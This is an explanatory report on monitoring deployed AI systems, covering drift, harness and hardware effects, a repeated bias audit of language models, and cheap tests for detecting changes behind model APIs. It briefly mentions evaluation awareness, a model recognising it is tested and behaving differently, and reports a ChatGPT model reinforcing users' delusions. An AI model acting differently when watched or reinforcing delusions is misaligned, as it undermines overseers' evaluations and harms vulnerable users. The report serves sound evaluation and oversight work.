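# Continuous validation of AI systems compared with annual evaluation

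## What can change after a test, and how testing regimes respond

An evaluation scores an AI system's outputs on a set of tasks, and the result shows how the system behaved on the day of the test. Under annual evaluation, companies, customers or regulators rely on that result for about a year, until the next test. Under continuous validation, testing continues while the system is in use, for example every week, after each update, or on the requests that real users send. The argument for this extra work is that the system in use may no longer match the one that passed.

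After a test, the inputs, the model, the system around the model, and the test itself can all change. These changes call for different remedies, but nobody can tell from a single score which of them occurred.

### The inputs and the model

A system's inputs change when different people start to use it, or when the same people start asking for different things. This is usually called distribution shift, meaning that the inputs or conditions the system now meets differ from those in the test. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a sepsis risk score from the company Epic, used at hundreds of US hospitals, that performed much worse there than Epic had claimed.

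The model can change while its name stays the same. Many organisations use a served model, which they reach through a provider's interface without controlling its weights (the numbers set in training) or its settings. Behaviour change, or drift, is a difference in what a system does on the same inputs at two dates, whatever the cause. One changed answer does not establish drift, because a language model often answers the same question differently when nothing has changed. Evaluators therefore measure rates over many questions and compare them with an earlier measurement, the baseline.

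### The system around the model

Users rarely interact with a model on its own. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, distinguishes the model from the product built on it, which adds document retrieval, filters, tools and memory. Any of these additions can change after release while the model's weights stay the same.

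In July 2026, OpenAI showed that the same model can get a very different test score when the software around it changes. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, or standard test, of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its official harness, the software that shows the model each screen and carries back its moves, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this setup, and 38.3% when staff kept the reasoning and summarised the old history instead of cutting it.

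OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but the foundation that runs the benchmark later measured a similar gap on games it does not fully publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for this newer model of 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's own way of managing long histories. On the standard harness, the score depended heavily on reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through before it acts. Astra scored 17.5% at "low", 62.7% at "max" and, unexpectedly, 35.2% at "none". On the other harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings. A baseline is usable only if it records the harness and the effort setting along with the model's name and score.

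Even a change of hardware can alter a model's answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models on 12 combinations of graphics-processor type, processor count and batch size (how many questions the machine handles at once). They made each model always pick its most probable next token, or word fragment, which in theory gives the same text every time, but the texts differed. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which processors add numbers slightly alters the total. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, that rounding can determine which one the model picks, and the answers differ from that point on.

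For one small reasoning model running in the common 16-bit number format BF16, accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, the largest in the paper's main results. The same model varied by about one point on the MATH500 mathematics problems, and the variation on AIME'24 disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic. The size of the hardware effect therefore depends heavily on the test, and a fall of a few points on a small set of long reasoning problems is weak evidence that anyone has changed the model.

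### The test

Scores can also change when evaluators correct their methods. METR, a research organisation, estimates a "50% time horizon" for AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered recent AI models' horizons by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. Comparing a model's horizon from before the correction with one from after it would show a decline even though the AI model had not changed.

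A test can also become outdated even if nobody changes it. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, lists China as the most populous country, but the answer is now India. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for such cases in five widely used benchmarks of factual knowledge. They searched the web for current answers to the questions whose answers change over time, then compared them with the answer keys. By July 2025, the keys were out of date on 24% to 64% of those questions, depending on the benchmark. On the benchmark Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 24% of the time-sensitive questions.

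These figures are probably somewhat rough. A language model extracted the current answers from the search results, and human reviewers judged about 90% of a sample of these extractions accurate, so some of the apparent ageing may be extraction error. Even so, a model with newer knowledge can score worse on an outdated test than the model it replaces.

### Splitting a change in risk

These causes usually arrive mixed together, and some simple algebra helps to pull them apart. Let f be the model, and let P be the distribution of cases it meets, each consisting of an input X and a right answer Y. Let ℓ be the loss, a number for how bad an output is. The risk of f on P is its average loss:

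R(f, P) = E_P[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

Here E_P means the average over cases from P. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer 0, the risk is just the error rate. (This is a narrower sense of "risk" than the everyday one.) Now write f₀ and P₀ for the model and the cases at the time of the test, and f₁ and P₁ for those of today. The change in risk is

R(f₁, P₁) − R(f₀, P₀) = [R(f₁, P₀) − R(f₀, P₀)] + [R(f₁, P₁) − R(f₁, P₀)]

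The equation is exact because the two R(f₁, P₀) terms cancel. The left-hand bracket is the effect of the new model on the old inputs, which evaluators can measure by rerunning the old test. The right-hand bracket is the effect of the new inputs on the new model, and evaluators need recent inputs and their correct answers to measure it.

New inputs can make a model perform worse in two ways. The questions may be different, or the right answers to the same questions may have changed, as happened with the question of which country is the most populous. Cai and colleagues developed a method for telling these apart when the model stays fixed. Their opening example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Its accuracy is 70% in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of the kinds that the model predicts badly,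 or people of the same description may have different chances of having a job in the two states. The method compares the model's losses in the two states on the kinds of people common to both, holding the mix of people constant, and attributes that difference to the changed relation between description and employment. It attributes the rest of the drop to the changed mix.

If only the mix has changed, developers may be able to reweight the data they have, but if the right answers have changed, they may need to collect new ones. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give clinical examples of both. A change in patient demographics is "covariate shift" (different inputs), while a new medical guideline can produce "concept drift" (different right answers). They add "label shift", in which an outcome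 becomes more or less common but looks the same when it occurs, as with seasonal flu. Economists have split disparities in a similar way since the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition of 1973, which *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) cites.

### An update that looks like an improvement

Suppose an assistant errs on 2% of routine questions and 20% of hard ones. When the evaluators build their test suite, one question in ten is hard, so the error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. Over the next few months users bring harder problems, until three questions in ten are hard. The error rate in use is now 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%, although the model is the same. The test suite still gives 3.8% because its mix of questions hasn't changed.

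Then the provider updates the model. It now errs on 1% of routine questions and 25% of hard ones.

| | 10% hard questions (the old suite) | 30% hard questions (current use) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| After the update | 3.4% | 8.2% |

The team that runs the suite sees the error rate fall from 3.8% to 3.4% and reports an improvement, but the real error rate has risen from 3.8% at the original test to 8.2%. By the equation above, the new model accounts for −0.4 points of this change and the new inputs for +4.8 points.

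That split doesn't clear the update of blame, because the result depends on which change is counted first. If the inputs change before the model, the inputs account for +3.6 points and the update for +0.8. The total is 4.4 points in either order, but the update's share differs because the update helps when hard questions are rare and hurts once they exceed one in six. A team deciding whether to reverse the update today should compare the old model's 7.4% on current inputs with the updated model's 8.2%, neither of which is in the old suite.

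*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) handles the problem of order with Shapley values from game theory, which average each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Here they would attribute +0.2 points to the update and +4.2 to the inputs. These averages don't show that the update's effect changes sign depending on the order.

In this case, the team can calculate the 8.2% error rate without writing new questions if it reports error rates for routine and hard questions separately and knows that three questions in ten are now hard. This only works if today's hard questions resemble those in the suite. Singapore AISI recommends breaking results down by category in any case, to show where a system performs badly.

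### Scheduled and rolling testing

Testing regimes respond to these changes in two broad ways. A scheduled regime carries out examinations at planned intervals. It may use an annual evaluation suite, a fixed set of tests that evaluators run about once a year, or a periodic audit, in which an independent party may examine records and company practices as well as outputs. Some laws require such audits. A rolling regime repeats its tests through the year, on a short schedule, on live data, or after a trigger, which is an event such as a model update or an alarm that prompts an unscheduled test. Some rolling tests take place in a risk testbed, a controlled environment with tasks, scoring and a threshold for one named risk. Evaluators maintain the testbed so that they can test successive versions of a system.

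In either regime, the evaluator must decide whether a difference between two measurements is real. Dolin and colleagues frame this as a hypothesis test. Let M₀ be the system's performance before deployment, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest drop its users can accept. The evaluator assumes that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ and signals a problem only if the data give enough evidence against that assumption. Dolin and colleagues treat whether the inputs have changed as a separate question, which is sensible because many input shifts leave performance unchanged and some improve it.

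A false alarm is a signal that something has changed when nothing has. Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when there is one. A stricter threshold for signalling a change reduces false alarms but also reduces power. The minimum detectable change is the smallest change that a test would detect in 80% of attempts at a stated false-alarm rate. It shrinks as the number of questions grows.

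Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm but shortens the detection delay, the time between a change and its detection. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per test, a team that tests every week can expect two or three false alarms a year, and if the tests are independent it has a 93% chance of at least one. Suppose a test has 80% power, and a lasting change happens on a random date. With yearly tests the average delay is nine months, made up of six months until the next test and three more because some tests miss the change. With weekly tests of the same power it is about five days. But if a team spreads one year's worth of questions over 52 weeks, each weekly test has much less power, and small changes may go unnoticed for a long time.

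Coverage is the share of relevant inputs, failure types and parts of the organisation that a regime examines, and testing more often does not increase it. In the example above, running the old suite weekly would have produced the wrong answer 52 times. Tests on live data avoid that problem, but Dolin and colleagues point out that the right answers for recent cases are often late, expensive or missing, so a monitoring team may know that the inputs have changed without knowing whether performance has fallen. Averages can also hide a decline in performance for one group of patients.

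Organisations can combine the regimes. Singapore AISI suggests rerunning the pre-release test suite as a regression set, and using the original evaluation to decide how often to reassess the system and what should trigger a closer look. Such planning seems to be uncommon in healthcare. A review that Dolin and colleagues cite found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

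### What practitioners told NIST

The broadest survey of monitoring for deployed AI systems is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, and draws on a review of 87 papers and three online workshops from April and May 2025. One workshop brought together 33 federal specialists, another 26 outside experts, and the third 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme.

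The result is a division of monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended;
- operational: whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service;
- human factors: whether it is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality;
- security: whether it withstands attacks and misuse;
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and directives;
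- large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects promote "human flourishing".

Repeated tests for behaviour change belong mainly to functionality. Here the workshop participants found it easier to name what to measure than to find good ways to measure it. They asked how to establish a baseline, how far a system may deviate from it before someone has to act, and how to notice that a model has become stale. They also lacked reliable sets of correct answers. Evaluation awareness, which came up under security, is a difficulty for every regime that relies on staged tests, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

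Rao and colleagues conclude that "best practices, validated methodologies, and common terminology" for monitoring are still nascent. Their evidence consists of opinions and published excerpts, with a literature cut-off in June 2025, so it cannot show how many companies monitor their systems or how well. It does show that people who work on the problem had no settled method and had not agreed on how often to monitor, or on whether a fixed schedule or particular events should determine the timing. One participant asked how monitoring differed from an audit, and the document lists the relationship between the two as an open question.

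## A bias audit repeated after a year

Repeating an audit is the most direct way to find out how long it stays accurate. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same test for bias in investment decisions three times within 13 months. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, which makes sense only if the tool behaves much the same throughout that time.

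Each call to a language model told it to act as an experienced venture capitalist, presented a short startup pitch, and asked whether it would invest and, if so, how many euros. The pitch, for an AI language-learning tool, stayed the same, and only the founder's name and university changed. The name signalled a gender and one of six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma). The university was either an elite one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Combining 36 names with six universities gave 216 founders, and each model assessed each founder 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model and pitch. If the Harvard founders get more money on average than the Utah founders, the university is the reason, because the names and the pitch are the same.

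Facchini tested four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026. On 18 and 19 October 2026, six models assessed this pitch and five new ones. The three rounds took 248,400 calls in total.

By the second round, three of the four original models were no longer available to the audit. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Together AI, which had hosted DeepSeek-V3.1, had withdrawn it from the service the audit used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its 2025 name. The date in that name marks it as a snapshot, a version that the provider offers as fixed.

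### The model that kept its name

Facchini expresses each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities 16,950 euros more on average than other founders, a premium of d = 0.47. A year later the premium was 12,966 euros, or d = 0.37. The prompt files from the two dates are byte-identical, so a change in wording cannot have caused the drop.

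| Effect on the amount (Cohen's d) | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name* | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name* | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name* | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name* | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name* | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China, not the US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
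| University in Britain, not the US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

*Compared with White American names.

A joint test of all nine changes between the first two dates gives F(9, 35) = 3.29 and p = 0.005. If nothing had changed, differences this large would turn up in about one comparison in 200. This is fairly strong evidence that the overall pattern changed.

The evidence is much weaker for any particular effect, and its strength depends on what counts as one observation. If each of the 5,400 replies counts separately, the fall in the elite premium is significant (p = 0.029 after a correction for testing nine effects), and so is the disappearance of the premium for French names (p < 0.001). But the experiment used only six French names, such as Marie Martin and Michel Bernard, and asking about the same six people many times doesn't show how the model treats other French names. Facchini's stricter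 test therefore counts each name as one observation, and no single effect remains significant after the correction. The French change comes closest, with p = 0.015 before the correction and 0.131 after it. The fall in the elite premium has p = 0.084 before and 0.585 after.

The elite premium may still have changed. Facchini calculates that the stricter test's minimum detectable change for this effect is 0.18 without the correction and at least 0.23 with it. The observed fall was 0.10, so the test would probably have missed it even if it was real. Further tests ruled out a change as large as 0.20 in the elite premium, but not in the premium for French names.

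The October round, run five weeks after the second audit, gives some idea of how much the results vary over a short time. None of GPT-4.1's nine effects had changed detectably, and the elite premium was 0.38. The change over the year was about four times the five-week change for French names. It was about equal to the five-week change for women and Latinx founders, so ordinary variation could account for all of it. With only one repeat, Facchini cannot estimate how large that variation usually is.

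A breakdown by country suggests that the preference for elite universities weakened mainly for the American pair. Harvard's advantage over Utah fell from 29,269 to 17,629 euros, while Oxford's over Sussex and Tsinghua's over Harbin barely changed. This analysis was exploratory, so another study could test whether the pattern holds.

The 2025 data have a more basic weakness because the software did not store the served-model string, the label in each response that names the model that answered. OpenAI's usage history no longer reaches back that far, so the only evidence that the replies came from GPT-4.1 is the code Facchini ran at the time. Facchini also formed the hypotheses about change over time after collecting the first two rounds, so the results can test consistency with the theory but cannot confirm it. The paper is a single preprint, and Facchini discloses that generative AI drafted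 substantial parts of the text and helped write the analysis scripts.

### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways that the answers obtained under one model name can change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it is delivered, for example through new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name.

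Provider documents contain examples of both. Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, which is version drift. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is product drift. Google announced this in its changelog, but according to Facchini the model's responses don't disclose it.

The replies alone cannot show which of the two happened to GPT-4.1. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. That fits version drift, but no document records such a change on a particular date between the two audits.

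When a provider retires a model, its customers usually move to the successor, and they may be tempted to carry the old audit over. Facchini compared four successors with the models they replaced:

| Provider | Elite premium, old model | Elite premium, successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12,966 euros (d = 0.37) | 24,987 euros (d = 0.34) |
| Google | 32,141 euros (d = 0.42) | 21,051 euros (d = 0.41) |
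| DeepSeek | 31,421 euros (d = 0.24) | 75,055 euros (d = 0.77) |
| Mistral | 24,084 euros (d = 0.23) | 19,691 euros (d = 0.51) |

The joint test over the nine effects finds a difference in all four pairs. But only the OpenAI models were audited on the same day. The models in the other pairs were audited a year apart, so those comparisons mix the effect of the new model with anything else that changed in the meantime. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remains statistically significant after correcting for all the comparisons.

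The table also shows that auditors using different measures could report opposite trends from the same data. At OpenAI, the premium nearly doubled in euros while d fell slightly. At Mistral, it shrank in euros while d more than doubled, because the new model's amounts were much less spread out and d divides the premium by their spread.

DeepSeek's premium for elite founders shifted from how much it gave them towards whether it funded them at all. The old model funded elite founders about 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave those it funded 30,435 euros more. The new model funds them 33 points more often but gives them only 9,403 euros more. An auditor who tracked only the amounts paid to funded founders would report that the bias had fallen by two thirds and miss the wider gap in funding rates.

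Some current models changed within five weeks. The elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from d = 0.71 in September to 0.88 in October, although the model's name and served-model string stayed the same. This shift is larger than GPT-4.1's over a year, and it holds under the stricter test by founder name. It is unclear whether it reflects a lasting change, because the first five repetitions of the October run took 48 minutes and the other twenty only 18, so conditions on Anthropic's servers may have changed partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of the September run, and Facchini attributes the later fall to the model's instability.

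### What the first audit still got right

The elite premium was positive in all sixteen runs of the original pitch, which covered ten different models from five providers. It ranged from d = 0.17 to 0.88, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Across the six pitches in October, the premium was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, even under the stricter test by name. The three exceptions all involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

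The September 2025 conclusion that language models favour founders from elite universities therefore still held a year later, even for Claude, which was not in the first audit. An old audit can remain good evidence about language models in general after its figures have stopped describing any model in use. A fund deciding whether to hide founders' universities from the model can rely on the old result, but a regulator setting a limit on the size of the effect needs a new measurement.

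Facchini builds a theory of "evidence anchoring" on this contrast. The theory classifies audits by whether the audited property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and by whether the organisation responsible for using the model controls changes to it. The difficult case is a class-wide property in a model that a provider controls. The bias persists, but the evidence for it applies to one model and expires when the provider changes that model. Facchini sees two remedies: testing the same property across a provider's successive models, or obliging providers to keep versions stable and disclose changes. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids this problem because it decides when the model changes.

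The experiments cover only that difficult case, and the choice of bias favours the theory. Facchini picked the elite premium because the experiments required a large bias present in all models, so its persistence is not very surprising. A flaw found in only one model, or a small bias that depends on fine-tuning, might well disappear with the next release. Facchini also does not claim that the premium is unfair, since education is not a protected attribute and investors may have economic reasons to value it.

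### Earlier comparisons

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known earlier study of this kind. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered as separate snapshots. In the most widely quoted result, from 500 questions on whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% and GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

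In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases, neither version checked the divisors. They argued that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while providers regularly adjust its behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning.

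A revised version of the study included composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This decline was smaller than the original one but still large, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the March version was only guessing. The choice of numbers may explain part of the disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise.

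The objection also applied to the programming test, which originally counted only code that ran without edits. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the rate instead rose from 52% to 70%. The June version wrote better code, but a program that ran its replies directly would have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes break products. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

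The distinction between what a model can do and what it does matters less for a bias audit, which measures what the model does. A rejected applicant is no better off if the model was capable of a different decision.

Chen and colleagues also ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey to see how much its answers varied by chance, a precaution that many later studies omit. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed. Only 2.8% changed between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version, so chance could not explain most of the difference. On a medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed, while its accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%. The new version had corrected some errors and made others, which a comparison of the two overall scores would largely hide.

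*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and found a much sharper reversal. Another language model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, and GPT-5 graded the replies. In mid-August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In early October, still under the same name, it showed clearly more helpful behaviour than harmful behaviour.

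The August data came from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, and the October data from the team's own run, so a difference in procedure might have produced the reversal. ChatGPT-4o's results were roughly the same on both dates, which makes this less likely. The size of the reversal is less certain. Human graders, who assessed only the October conversations, found about 2.6 times as much helpful as harmful behaviour, a much smaller gap than the tenfold difference in August.

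The team queried gpt-5-chat-latest, a name that OpenAI defines as pointing to whichever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. A careful auditor who read the documentation would therefore expect the model behind that name to change, and product drift is the most likely explanation for the changed results. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if models can change like this, which goes too far because one of their two models hardly changed.

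According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), neither of these studies states the smallest change it could have measured. Facchini does, so readers can see that the audit was too coarse to confirm a shift of 0.10 by founder name.

### Notice periods and re-audits

Facchini examined the documentation and contracts of the five model providers and Together AI to find out what notice customers get before a model is changed or retired, and classified 43 passages. One person did the classification with help from a language model, and no second person checked it. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay stable or that the provider will announce changes to it. The notice periods for retiring a model appear in documentation that the provider can edit at any time.

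OpenAI and Mistral both state that they give six months' notice before shutting down generally available models. In the audited cases both gave three: OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, and Mistral gave similar notice for Mistral Large 2411. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's list of shutdowns shows that it gave the full six months for GPT-5.1, from 1 October 2026 to 1 April 2027. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Together AI states two to three weeks, and only three days when it redirects requests to another model. Google states no minimum for stable versions.

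Facchini stresses that none of these periods covers the year between two audits, but they don't need to if the organisation acts on the notice. Six months is probably enough time to audit a successor before switching to it, and even 60 days may be enough. But an organisation that waits for its next annual audit could use an unaudited model for most of a year.

The main proposal is therefore to repeat an audit when the model changes instead of on a fixed date. Organisations would use a fixed version where the provider offers one and record which model answered each request. They would run a new audit after a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the technical identifiers returned with a response. Facchini also suggests that regulators require providers to announce changes and to identify the exact model version in every response.

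These triggers would work for product drift, which providers usually date and announce. They would have missed the change in GPT-4.1, because OpenAI's retirement notice came a month after the second audit found the change. They would also have missed the shift in Claude Fable 5.1, where the served-model string stayed the same. To catch such changes, an organisation has to keep testing the model even when the provider has announced nothing. It can repeat the audit at short intervals, or run a cheaper test that triggers the full audit when it detects a change. To establish a shift as small as GPT-4.1's, an auditor would also need more than 36 names.

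## Low-cost tests of whether an API still serves the same model

Few organisations could repeat a 5,400-call bias audit every hour, but they can cheaply check whether a model still gives the same range of answers to a few fixed prompts. The check starts by assuming that an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, returns the same distribution of outputs as before. Any systematic difference, good or bad, is evidence against that assumption, so the check does not measure quality or safety. Nobody has to grade the answers, so the prompts can be as short as one letter.

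### Why identical requests get different answers

A served model's answers vary even when nobody has updated it, partly by design. Language models usually choose each token at random, weighted by the probabilities they have calculated, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up. At temperature zero the system always chooses the most probable token, but Yuan and colleagues' hardware experiment showed that rounding can still change the answers.

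The rounding depends largely on the server's workload, because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab found that the usual programs for these calculations can give identical results for identical batches, but not for the same request in different batches. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the content of the other requests normally makes no difference, because only the grouping of the additions changes. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, are an exception. *DiFR* (2025) reports that the other requests can affect which subnetworks process a token.

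Providers could remove much of this variation with software whose results don't depend on how requests are batched, but only as long as the hardware and the rest of the software stay the same. Customers can't count on that, so they need a baseline of repeated runs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, and the probabilities of its first output token fluctuated around their averages throughout. Two sets of runs from an unchanged model will usually differ somewhat, so new runs are evidence of a change only if they differ from the baseline by more than that usual amount. The baseline should also cover busy and quiet hours, or heavy traffic could be mistaken for an update.

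### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test that most later work uses as a benchmark. The tester collects one sample of answers from a trusted reference, such as the published weights or the same API at an earlier date, and another from the API today. For two answers to the same prompt, let k be the number of positions at which they have the same token. With y and y′ drawn from the reference and z and z′ from the API, the statistic estimates

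MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and E for an average over pairs of answers. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and two answers from different sources match at 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. It would be close to zero if both sources behaved alike. The tester shuffles all the answers into two new groups many times and recalculates the statistic each time to see how large a value chance can produce. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original value.

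In the main simulations, the model continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles. With about ten answers per fragment from each source and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarking and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save money). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time when the model had been trained on 1,000 examples for a single pass.

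In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one provider's API for one of four Llama models from Meta. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the published weights, and 11 of the 31 did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the sample answers from its model varied less than the original model's. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and Liang, a co-author, discloses that he co-founded that company.

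A large distance does not necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of endpoints produced very different text but were almost equally accurate, often because both failed nearly every problem in different ways.

### Tracking the first token's probabilities

Written answers reveal little of what the model has calculated. Before choosing a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones, called logprobs. In Chauvin and colleagues' method, the tester sends "x", requests a single output token with its logprobs, and repeats this ten times for the baseline and ten times for the new sample. If a token is missing from one of the returned lists, it gets the lowest logprob on that list. The statistic is

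S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

where n is the number of different tokens returned, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are token i's average logprobs in the two samples. Shuffling the 20 responses again gives the p-value.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise or deleting weights. They compared their test with model equality testing and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. In the table, AUC is the probability that a test's statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

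| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clear advantage of logprob tracking is its lower price. Judging by the token counts, these prices cover one request per prompt each hour, so collecting ten new responses takes ten hours. Running a complete logprob test every hour would cost only about $1.40 a year.

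The test reliably detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was much worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. In one small model, 256 LoRA steps changed the combined weights about as much as one ordinary step.

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 responses with the next, and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule produced 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The team contacted four providers, but none confirmed a change. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown.

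The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned logprobs.

### Prompts that sit on a border

A newer method by part of the same group needs only the text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most probable first token. At temperature zero, the server's rounding noise determines which one is returned, so the answer to the same prompt varies. A slight change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from almost any small change in the weights grows without limit relative to the noise if the tokens are exactly tied, and vanishes if one token is clearly the most probable.

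The team finds such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It samples each of five of these border inputs 50 times for the baseline and three times in every later test. The test statistic is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the answers' old and new frequencies, averaged over the prompts. If a prompt used to get two answers equally often and now gets only one, its distance is 0.5. But even if the model hasn't changed, three samples from such a prompt will all match a quarter of the time, so using a single prompt would give too many false alarms.

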